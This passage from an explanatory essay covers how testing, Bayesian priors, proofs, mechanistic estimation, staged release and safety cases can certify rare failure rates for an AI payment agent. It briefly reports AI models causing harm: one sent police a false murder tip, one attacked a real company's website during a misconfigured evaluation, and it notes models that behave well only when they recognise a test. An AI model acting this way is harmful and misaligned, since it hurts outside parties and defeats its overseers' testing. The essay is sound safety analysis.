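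| Liu and colleagues | Small story-writing model | about 1 in 80,000 | 1 million stories per opening |
| Parulekar and Liu | Models with one to four layers | 1 in a billion | 4.3 billion inputs per kind of text |

Experiments give some support to failure-rate estimates down to about one in 10,000 for a single request to a modern language model. Estimates near one in a million can be calculated, but a bank that used one would be assuming that a method checked on smaller models or more common failures also works for its agent. Payment orders are harder to assess because the agent acts over several steps and customers may reply. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user in such cases, but they haven't tested this.

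Better samplers will not remove the need for assumptions about where the failures are. Suppose all possible orders are divided into a million groups, each making up one in a million orders in use. However the tester alters the sampling, the groups' shares of the test add up to one, so at least one group makes up no more than one in a million test orders. If the agent fails only on that group, the altered test is no more likely to reveal the problem than an ordinary one. It therefore still takes about three million failure-free trials to support a certificate that must hold wherever the failures are. With the test in which half the orders concern suppliers who changed banks, it would take six million, because all other orders are only half as common as in use.

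Showing that an agent is too unreliable takes far fewer trials than showing that it is reliable enough. If the agent misdirects 10 of 200 payments to suppliers who changed banks, its failure rate on such orders is at least 2.7% at 95% confidence. These orders alone produce at least 2.7 failures per million orders of all kinds, and failures on other orders can only add to that, so the bank can reject the agent after 200 trials.

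Certification can take just as few trials if the bank can rule out failures on all other orders. The agent would then meet the limit of one in a million as long as it misdirected fewer than one in 100 payments to suppliers who had changed banks, and 299 failure-free trials of such payments would show that. If the bank doesn't know that the other orders are safe, it needs the ordinary test, which takes 2,995,432 more trials.

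## Using knowledge of a system's design in place of trials

The bank could certify its agent after 299 trials if it knew that only one kind of order could go wrong. Ordinary trials are too slow to establish that, so the bank has to learn it from the system's design. It could rely on a belief about the quality of the engineering, a proof about the software, or an analysis of the numbers inside a neural network. All of these can replace trials, but they require the bank to trust something it hasn't tested.

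### How a prior changes the count

Suppose the bank's engineers expect about one misdirected payment in 2 million orders, but aren't sure. A common way to express this is an exponential prior, which gives each possible failure rate λ the density

b · e^(−bλ), where b = 2,000,000.

The average of this prior is 1/b, or one in 2 million. After n failure-free orders, Bayes' theorem multiplies the density by the chance of such a record, which is about e^(−nλ). The result is another exponential distribution with b + n in place of b. The probability that the rate is at or above p₀ is then e^(−(b + n)p₀), which falls to 5% when

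n ≈ 3/p₀ − b.

The prior therefore counts as 2 million failure-free orders that nobody ran, and the bank needs only about a million real ones.

A low expected failure rate isn't enough to justify approving the agent without trials, because the number of trials needed also depends on the shape of the prior. If the engineers had expected one failure in 3 million orders, their exponential prior would have put the chance of missing the requirement at 5% from the start, and the formula would have given zero trials. The average is the same if the agent has a two-thirds chance of being perfect and a one-third chance of having a failure rate of exactly one in a million. An engineer with that view would need about 2.25 million failure-free orders to reduce the chance of missing the requirement from one in three to 5%. The engineers chose the exponential shape because it makes the algebra easy.

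Priors that sound neutral also affect the number of trials required. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, compare two that regulatory guidance suggests. The uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, requires one trial fewer than the ordinary failure-free test. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, and for the bank's threshold it requires about 1.9 million trials instead of 3 million. The difference is this large because the data contain no failures; with many failures, the choice between these priors would hardly matter.

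### Using the worst prior that fits

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, instead of a complete prior. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. Their assessor gives a probability θ that the car's death rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The assessor also states a floor that no car can beat, because even perfect software can't prevent every tyre or engine failure. If the car then drives n miles without a death, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest at p₀, the rate to be ruled out. A bad car at p₀ is the hardest to tell from a good one. The probability that the car meets the requirement is then at least

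θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% gives

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p₀ − ε).

In their example, p₀ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a hundredth of that. They give the distances for prior beliefs of 10% and 90%. The other entries below follow from the formula. For the payment agent, the goal is one failure in 100 million orders.

| Prior probability that the system meets its goal | Miles without a death | Orders without a failure |
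|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none | none |
| Ordinary failure-free test, no prior | 275 million | 3.0 million |

An assessor who thinks there is about a 50% chance that the system meets the goal needs roughly the same test as one who uses no prior. A more sceptical assessor needs a longer test, and one who starts at 95% needs no test, because that belief is already the conclusion the test would support. The method never supports a claim stricter than the goal, however long the record, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower failure rates.

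A single failure greatly increases the amount of testing required. With 90% prior belief, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that good would almost never have had a fatal crash, so the death is strong evidence of a bad car. If the bank sets its agent's floor at one failure in a trillion orders, one misdirected payment raises the requirement from 0.75 million orders to 14.6 million. The ordinary test needs 4.7 million when it allows one failure. Zhao and colleagues defend this harshness on public safety grounds. An assessor who can justify a higher floor will face a smaller increase.

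The same approach can count one software version's record toward the next, which matters for AI systems because developers update them often. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death before an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The 170 million figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor has stated no direct belief that the new version meets the goal.

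At 80%, a very long record for the old version eventually makes the requirement for the new one even longer. Such a record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, and under the worst prior, the update made things worse if the old version was almost perfect.

Assessors may prefer to predict the next period of use instead of bounding a failure rate. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. A simple case shows how much a belief in perfection can add. Let θ now be the probability that the agent has no faults at all, with nothing assumed about its failure rate if it has some. After n failure-free orders, the chance of another n without a failure is at least the smallest value of

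[θ + (1 − θ)s²] / [θ + (1 − θ)s],

where s, the chance that a faulty agent gets through n orders, can be anything from 0 to 1. The minimum is 97% if θ is 90%, 83% if θ is 50%, and 48% if θ is 10%. In the 1993 analysis by Littlewood and Strigini, a very open prior gave only an even chance.

Which prior is most conservative depends on the question. The prior that gives the highest expected death rate differs from the one that gives the lowest chance of meeting the limit. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses either prior to answer the other question will get an answer that is too optimistic.

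The method's obvious weakness is that it depends so heavily on the 90%. A car developer has an interest in stating a high number, and there is no way to check it mathematically. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had collected little evidence on how often its claims of this kind proved true.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the belief can be about the car's safety system instead of its neural network. Many self-driving cars have a separate safety system that can bring the car to a stop. This system can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, and past systems verified the same way give some idea of how often those methods succeed. That seems a reasonable basis for a moderate belief. Zhao and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how to support beliefs strong enough for the reliability people want from these cars.

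### Proving part of the program correct

A mathematical proof can rule out failures on a whole group of inputs without any trials. Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, combines proofs with sampling. It runs a program on a few inputs and records which branches of the code they follow. It then uses an automatic theorem prover to check whether every input in some region must follow the same branches and give a correct result. If the prover confirms this, the tool needs no more runs from that region. If the prover can't decide, the tool can divide the region further or sample inputs from it.

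One example is a small safety monitor that receives whole numbers, mostly small ones. It always works for numbers below 50, which make up 99.4% of its inputs, and one proof establishes this. For larger numbers, the monitor uses a condition that may be too complicated for the prover, so the tool takes its remaining samples only from that 0.6% of inputs.

Let w be the share of use that remains unproved. The failure rate of the whole program is w times the failure rate within that share. To show that the whole rate is below p₀, the tester has to show that the rate within the unproved share is below p₀/w, which takes

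n ≈ 3w/p₀

failure-free runs from that share. A limit of one failure in a billion runs normally takes three billion trials. If the prover clears all but a thousandth of use, three million are enough, and if it clears all but a millionth, 3,000 are enough. Once the unproved share is no larger than p₀, the tester needs no trials, because the program would meet the limit even if it failed on every unproved input.

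Ray and Thakkar calculated these savings but didn't run such a test. Their experiments involved more common events and usually allowed at most 2,000 runs per program. In one, the tool tested whether a server's rate of high load, about 0.67%, was above or below a limit. It needed about 520 runs even when the limit was extremely close to the true rate. Ordinary sampling couldn't determine the answer within 200,000 runs when the limit was within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate.

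The results on a broader set of programs were more mixed. Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs from a software verification competition, but only 126 reached the final comparison. Among the rest, 158 used features the tool doesn't support, such as decimal numbers, and 147 exceeded the time limit. DiSE found the exact rate for 59 of the 126, compared with 51 for a method that used only proofs. But ordinary sampling did better than DiSE on 62 of the 126. A proof helps most when failures are rare and confined to a part of the program that the prover can isolate.

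None of these programs was a neural network, and networks are likely to be much harder to verify. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero, so each unit acts as a branch. A network with 1,000 of these units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, combinations of branches. One combination covered almost all use of the safety monitor, but similar inputs to a network often follow different combinations, so proving one combination safe covers very little of the network's use. Provers can reason about many combinations together with approximate bounds, but those bounds tend to become looser with each layer.

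A language model is even harder to verify because a proof has to cover its random choices as well as its inputs. The proof also needs an exact definition of failure, and a theorem prover cannot use one that depends on "the account that the customer meant."

The bank could reduce the number of trials it needs by proving that software around the agent works correctly. Suppose 99.9% of orders quote a supplier's reference number, and ordinary code looks up the account and sends the money there, whatever the agent suggests. If the bank proves that this code works, the agent's mistakes can misdirect only the other 0.1% of orders. Certifying an overall failure rate of one in a million then takes about 3,000 failure-free trials drawn from that 0.1%.

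The bank would still have to trust the theorem prover, the supplier list and its estimate of the unproved share. If an attacker changes an account number on the list, the code will send the money to the wrong account even though the proof is valid. If 1% of orders turn out to lack a reference number, the bank will need 30,000 trials instead of 3,000. Ray and Thakkar acknowledge that their guarantee assumes exact knowledge of the operating conditions, and they leave uncertainty about those conditions to future work.

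### Estimating failures from inside a network

Even when no proof is possible, the developer of a neural network can read every number in it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wants to use those numbers to estimate how often a network will do something catastrophic. Its paper *Competing with sampling* illustrates the basic idea with the following example.

Suppose a program flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

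10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Observing such an event directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the three separate rates takes about three million, a million for each condition.

Three million samples would give only a very rough estimate. In a million samples, each condition would be true once on average, but about 37% of the time it would not be true in any of them, so the estimated product would be zero in roughly three cases out of four. Measuring each rate with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 300 million samples in total, which is still billions of times fewer than 10¹⁸.

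The larger risk is that the conditions share a cause, as the failures of redundant programs often do. If one input in a billion made all three conditions true, the chance of a catastrophe would be a billion times the estimate, and three million samples would almost certainly not reveal it. The saving in samples therefore depends on how sound the analysis that established independence is.

### The matching sampling principle

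The Center's wider research rests on a conjecture it calls the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has a short explanation of its structure, and that an algorithm given this explanation can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with about the same amount of computation. Sampling with N runs has an average squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N, so the algorithm's error must be no larger than that.

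The algorithm must also be "mechanistic". The Center has no formal definition of this, but the main requirement is that the algorithm never rely on unchecked inputs resembling those it has checked. Suppose a network outputs either 0 or 1, and the algorithm checks 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm that started from an estimate of 0 and had no other information about the network would estimate 100/2ⁿ. Any higher estimate would have to be based on the network's structure.

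This is a sensible precaution against a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Good behaviour on test inputs would be evidence only about those inputs, unless the model's structure explained that behaviour.

An explanation could satisfy the principle trivially by containing the correct average. To prevent this, the Center requires the algorithm to answer a question chosen at random from a large family of questions about the network. The explanation would not have room for all the answers, so it would have to describe something more general.

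The Center argues, plausibly but without proof, that such explanations should exist because a large departure from what a simple calculation predicts must have a cause. If a circuit is predicted to output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time, some of its parts may share inputs, which the explanation can point out. Or only ten of its input digits may matter, in which case the algorithm can check all 1,024 combinations.

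A stronger version of the conjecture is false. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, had conjectured that a mechanistic algorithm could always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. They found algorithms that do this for several mathematical problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not settle whether mechanistic algorithms can always at least match sampling.

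### Results on random networks

The clearest success so far is with networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks without running them on any input. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

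The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs, which here is a normal distribution. It calculates the averages and correlations of the first layer's activity, uses those to calculate the second layer's, and continues to the output. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many nearly independent contributions, so the sums are close to normally distributed. The method tracks the largest departures from a normal distribution using quantities called cumulants.

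To reach a target error of ε on a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the method takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, using somewhat different units from those in their main experiments. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

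The method did even better on rare events, in which a value inside the network exceeded a high cutoff. Using as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling would need about 6.3 million runs for the same accuracy, roughly 1,100 times as much computation. The method continued to beat the alternatives down to probabilities almost 100 times lower still.

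These rates are close to the one in a million that the bank cares about, but the result is not a certificate. The 30% is an average error over many random networks, so the error for a particular network could be larger, and the method gives no upper bound at a stated confidence level. The method uses fewer arithmetic operations than sampling, but the current programs often take longer to run, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

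Depth is another problem, as the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) invited outsiders to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. In the contest's first main phase, the networks had 32 layers, and the best entries mostly used variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to wider networks with 16 layers, partly to give methods like the Center's a better chance.

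### The distance to trained language models

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything. Training coordinates the weights, so departures from the bell curve that the method ignores can matter. The Center acknowledges that its method depends on random weights and would need some kind of additional advice to work on trained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on several other mathematical problems, but none involves learned weights.

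The Center has also studied very small trained models. The largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They put substantial effort into a model with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully, according to *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller language models in the experiments on rare harmful answers, has about eight billion parameters, roughly 250 million times as many as the 32-parameter model.

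Real inputs are also harder to analyse, because customers' payment orders don't follow a distribution with a simple formula, as the random networks' inputs did. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes learning the distribution of inputs from examples while still analysing the model mechanistically. The justification is that training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, whereas nothing has shaped the customers' orders to do so. This is reasonable for ordinary customers, but fraudsters do choose their orders to exploit the agent. The Center has so far spent little time on the problem of real inputs.

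A more basic objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does on particular inputs. If a network's weights could hide a dangerous behaviour in this way, studying the finished network would be no better than testing it.

The Center accepts this and proposes to record each piece of structure in the network as it forms during training. It hopes that finding the explanation this way would take no longer than training the network. But its researchers don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning learned structure into a better estimate, and they say that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. If the approach works, a bank that licenses a finished model will depend on the developer having recorded the explanation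 during training.

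## Deciding on deployment when the failure rate cannot be certified

Most developers of AI agents do not have the millions of realistic trials needed to certify a very low failure rate, and do not understand the network well enough to do without them. They still have to decide whether to release the agent. Aircraft makers have had a similar problem for decades, because regulators limit some failures to rates too low for anyone to confirm by testing.

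### The rates that rules require

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sets lower rate limits for failures with worse effects. The limit is about one per billion flight hours for catastrophic failures, which cause several deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. It is 100 times higher for hazardous failures, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and 100 times higher again for major failures, which may cause injuries.

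IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the one that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. It defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), sets the lowest failure rate that a developer may claim for a single system.

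| Limit | Highest rate | Failure-free record at 95% confidence | Time with 1,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, major failure | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 12.5 days |
| Airliner, hazardous failure | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3.4 years |
| Airliner, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342 years |
| IEC 61508, lowest claim for a system that acts on demand | 1 in 100,000 demands | 300,000 demands | depends on the length of a demand |
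| IEC 61508, lowest claim for a system that runs continuously | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342 years |

Neither the FAA nor the IEC expects anyone to test for three billion hours. The FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and manufacturers usually calculate the probability that several parts fail together. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers may follow documented procedures for designing and checking the software, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. The IEC takes a similar approach to design faults, which include all software faults. It accepts that the probability of failures from these faults "cannot in general be quantified", but lets a developer claim the target rate after meeting all the standard's requirements.

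Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, defend certification by procedure. They report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service was lost because software written to the main aviation guideline failed to meet its requirements. In several accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. This record is good evidence for that way of writing software, but much weaker evidence for language models, because nobody writes down exact requirements for most of what the models do.

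AI laws generally do not set a maximum failure rate. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the developer to declare the figure. California's 2025 law on advanced models defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, but sets no maximum probability.

Companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, and describe the remaining risk in words. Anthropic described the risk from harmful actions its models take largely on their own as low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). An exception is xAI's August 2025 framework, which required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Testers can certify that rate with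 59 failure-free trials.

### What a month of testing can certify

Suppose a developer has 30 days to test a finished model before release. A month has 2,592,000 seconds, so at one short prompt a second the developer can run about 2.6 million trials. If none fails, the rule of three gives a bound of

3 / 2,592,000 ≈ 1.16 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in 865,000. Reaching one in a million would take almost five more days.

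Longer tasks give fewer trials. The next table assumes the developer runs 1,000 copies of the agent at a time and sees no failures.

| Length of one task | Trials in 30 days | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 720,000 | 1 in 240,000 |
| 1 day | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 week | 4,000 | 1 in 1,300 |

To certify a failure rate of one in a million on day-long tasks within the month, the developer would have to run about 100,000 copies of the agent at once. Someone also has to score the results. If a person needs ten minutes to check each task, checking 30,000 tasks takes 5,000 hours.

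Few developers could find billions of independent, realistic prompts, or a judge accurate enough to find one harmful answer among a billion. For short prompts, these are bigger obstacles than computing speed, since a developer could send 1,000 prompts a second and collect 2.6 billion answers in a month.

### Expected loss

A bank that can certify only one in 10,000 may still have good reason to use its agent, depending on what a failure costs. The expected loss over a year is

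L = p · N · H,

where p is the failure rate, N is the number of uses in the year and H is the average harm per failure. With the upper bound 3/n in place of p, the formula gives an upper limit on the expected loss at 95% confidence. Rearranging it gives the number of failure-free trials needed to keep the expected loss below L:

n ≈ 3NH / L.

The number of trials required therefore grows in proportion to the harm. The table compares three uses, each with its own record of 30,000 failure-free trials. All the costs are invented.

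| Use | Uses a year | Cost of one failure | Upper limit on expected yearly loss | Trials needed to limit it to €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments that the bank can reverse for a day | 365,000 | €100 | €3,650 | 11,000 |
| Payments that are final | 365,000 | €5,000 | €182,500 | 550,000 |
| Daily settlement with other banks | 365 | €10 billion | €365 million | 1.1 billion |

The same record is long enough for the first use but far too short for the third. Making payments reversible reduces the testing the bank needs by a factor of 50, because each failure costs a fiftieth as much, even though the agent's failure rate stays the same.

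Another reason expected loss is a poor guide to the third use is that one large loss could bankrupt the bank in the first year, leaving no later years to average it over. A limit of €365 million a year corresponds to a chance of up to 3.6% that the bank loses €10 billion. For harms that nobody can recover from, a decision-maker needs a limit on the probability as well as on the expected loss.

The bank should also compare the agent with whatever it would use instead. If the bank's clerks misdirect one payment in 5,000, an agent that misdirects fewer than one in 10,000 is an improvement, and waiting for three million trials would leave customers with the worse service. But every copy of the agent has the same faults, which a fraudster can exploit repeatedly, while clerks mostly make separate mistakes. The comparison should therefore include the largest loss as well as the average.

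### Releasing in stages

A bank can also limit the harm by releasing the agent to a few customers first and adding more as the record grows. After n failure-free orders, the upper limit on the expected number of failures in a stage of m more orders is 3m/n. A bank willing to accept a limit of three expected failures per stage can therefore make each stage as large as the record before it.

| Stage | Orders in the stage | Upper bound on the failure rate at the start |
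|---|---|---|
| Test before release | 30,000 | none |
| 1 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 4 | 240,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 5 | 480,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 6 | 960,000 | 1 in 320,000 |
| 7 | 1,920,000 | 1 in 640,000 |

An agent that completes all seven stages has handled 3.84 million orders without a failure, which certifies a failure rate below one in a million at 95% confidence. Checking the record after every stage doesn't weaken that confidence level, as long as one failure ends the release.

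The bank must wait for complaints before it starts the next stage. If it handles 100,000 orders a day and customers take three weeks to notice a missing payment, the seven stages take 38 days of processing and 147 days of waiting. The waiting is worthwhile. If the agent's true failure rate is one in 10,000, it would misdirect about 210 payments in the first three weeks if the bank released it to everyone at once. Stage 1 would limit this to about three.

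Many good agents will fail at some stage of the schedule. An agent with half the permitted failure rate has a 15% chance of completing it without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini's even chance of another failure-free period came from an open prior. Under that prior, an agent that passed its pre-release test without a failure has one chance in 128 of passing all seven stages. The bank therefore needs to decide in advance what it will do after a failure. It could repair the agent and return to stage 1, or use Wald's sequential test, which can continue after a failure.

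Staging offers little protection when a single failure would be a catastrophe. To keep the expected number of failures in each stage below 0.001, the bank could put only ten orders in stage 1. Reaching three million orders would then take about 13,800 stages, and the small risks from each stage would add up to a large one.

A staged release is also a test on the public, in which the early customers take most of the risk and the bank and later customers get most of the benefit. Customers in stage 1 face a failure rate that may be as high as one in 10,000. For those who join after stage 7, the upper bound is 128 times lower.

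The usual reply is that any release exposes the public, and releasing to everyone at once exposes more people to the same unknown failure rate. The bank can also ask for volunteers, tell them the bound and promise refunds. Before stage 1, it can let the agent propose payments while clerks make the real ones, which adds trials without risking anyone's money. This reply is convincing for refundable payments, but much less so when a failure hurts people who never agreed to take part, such as a pedestrian hit by a car, or when no refund could make up for the harm.

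### Records from elsewhere

If another bank has already used the agent for three million orders without a failure, the new bank may want to cite that record as a reason to skip the stages. Engineers call this a "proven in use" argument. IEC 61508 allows it, but the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the conditions as very demanding. The user needs recorded hours of operation, a history of software versions, evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable, and a system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones.

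Under IEC (2000), software in continuous operation needs a record of three million failure-free hours for safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and three billion for SIL 4. The record counts only if it comes from an identical version running on similar inputs, with an effective system for reporting failures. A later specification, IEC (2016), covers such claims for existing software only at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

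Decades of operation without a failure can still be too few hours to meet a standard. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, describes reviewing a company's claim that its software was fit for new American nuclear reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Fifty years of continuous running at one plant is 438,000 hours, about a seventh of what IEC's table requires for SIL 1.

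A change of users can be manageable if the bank knows how the mix of orders differs. Let r be the largest factor by which any kind of order is more common at the new bank than at the old one. If the agent treats each order the same way at both banks, then

failure rate at the new bank ≤ r × failure rate at the old bank.

In the earlier example, orders for suppliers who had recently changed banks were 100 times as common at the second bank, so r = 100. Three million failure-free orders at the first bank therefore put the failure rate at the second below one in 10,000, the same bound that 30,000 failure-free orders at the second bank would give. If the second bank receives any kind of order that the first never did, r is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

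Software can behave very differently after a small change in its input. For this reason, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating critical software, rejects the idea that slightly different conditions need only slightly reduce an assessor's confidence. The European rocket Ariane 5, for example, reused guidance software that had been dependable in Ariane 4. The software's assumptions about the rocket's flight no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically (US National Research Council, *Software for Dependable Systems*, 2007).

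Even the passage of time can change the conditions. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Running 1,000 copies over the same period would have produced 35 million failure-free hours, none of them on a 29 February.

A new version is harder to allow for than new users, because an update can change how the agent handles any order. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) states the conditions under which its argument about one model, Claude Opus 4, also covers a later one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 met the conditions and that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. This is more careful than assuming that the old record applies to every update. But the bank would still need evidence that models meeting such conditions fail at similar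 rates. Conservative Bayesian inference shows how much extra testing a modest doubt about that can require.

### Failures nobody notices

An operating record is evidence of a low failure rate only if somebody would have noticed the failures. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police criticised the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

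Before 7 October, anyone outside the company who counted known failures would have scored that run as a success. If failures can take 81 days to come to light, the last 81 days of any record can't yet be counted, which at 1,000 tasks a day means 81,000 tasks. At the end of a 30-day test that relied on outsiders to report problems, the tester could not safely score any of the trials.

Searching the logs can shorten the delay, but the searches are large. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet during evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

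A developer can measure how often such a search misses failures by hiding known failures among the transcripts. If the developer hides 299 failures and the search finds them all, it misses fewer than 1% of failures of that kind, at 95% confidence. The search may still miss kinds of failure that the developer didn't think to include.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Research Council calls it a dependability case and recommends starting from explicit claims. Each claim specifies a property of the system, how dependable that property is (preferably as a number), and the assumptions made about the environment. The evidence usually combines tests with analysis, because tests alone are rarely enough.

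The bank's main claim might be that the whole payment system misdirects fewer than one payment in 50,000. To support it, the bank could test the agent, prove that a simple separate program blocks any payment whose account doesn't match the supplier's, and audit the supplier list that program uses.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how to combine evidence of this kind. Let A be the assessor's estimate of the probability that the agent fails on an order, and B the probability that the simple program has any fault at all. Let C be the probability that a shared cause, such as a wrong entry in the supplier list, defeats both. The probability that the whole system fails on an order is then at most

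C + (1 − C) · A · B.

If A and B are both one in 1,000 and C is one in 100,000, the result is about one in 91,000. The bank could reach these figures without millions of trials.

Multiplying A and B is reasonable, unlike multiplying the failure rates of two redundant programs, because B, the probability that the simple program has a fault, is the same for every order. The formula also assumes the worst case, in which a faulty simple program fails whenever the agent does.

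Almost all of the remaining risk comes from C, and further trials of the agent would not reduce it. According to the chapter, no one in the British nuclear industry may claim a probability of shared faults below one in 100,000 per operating hour. If a similar limit applied per order, the bank could not claim a failure rate of one in a million for this design, however good its agent was.

Developers' arguments about catastrophic AI failures usually concern what the model can do, what it tends to do and what would stop it. Anthropic's pilot report drew on tests of Claude Opus 4's capabilities, audits of its behaviour and monitoring data. Such an argument can work without millions of trials. For example, how often a model would attempt a catastrophic plan matters little if it lacks the skill to carry it out.

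However, doubt about the argument itself can outweigh the risk that the argument calculates. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million a year, and a reviewer is 99% sure that the reasoning is sound. If it is unsound, the reviewer thinks that the chance is one in 1,000. The overall chance is

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1.1/100,000,

about 11 times the stated figure. To bring the overall chance below two in a million, the reviewer would have to be at least 99.9% sure of the reasoning.

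Assumptions can also stop being true without anyone noticing. Contractors held 133 million chats with Anthropic's models while the filters against bioweapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company later corrected a safety report that had rated the risk "very low". Regular checks that the filters were running on live conversations might have revealed the problem, but more tests of how well they worked would not have.

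When the evidence for a strong claim would cost too much to gather, the National Research Council suggests limiting what the system does. The bank could let its agent repeat only payments that have already reached the right account. For these, the agent only needs to copy the plan that worked, as long as the account hasn't changed. Clerks would handle all new suppliers and account changes.
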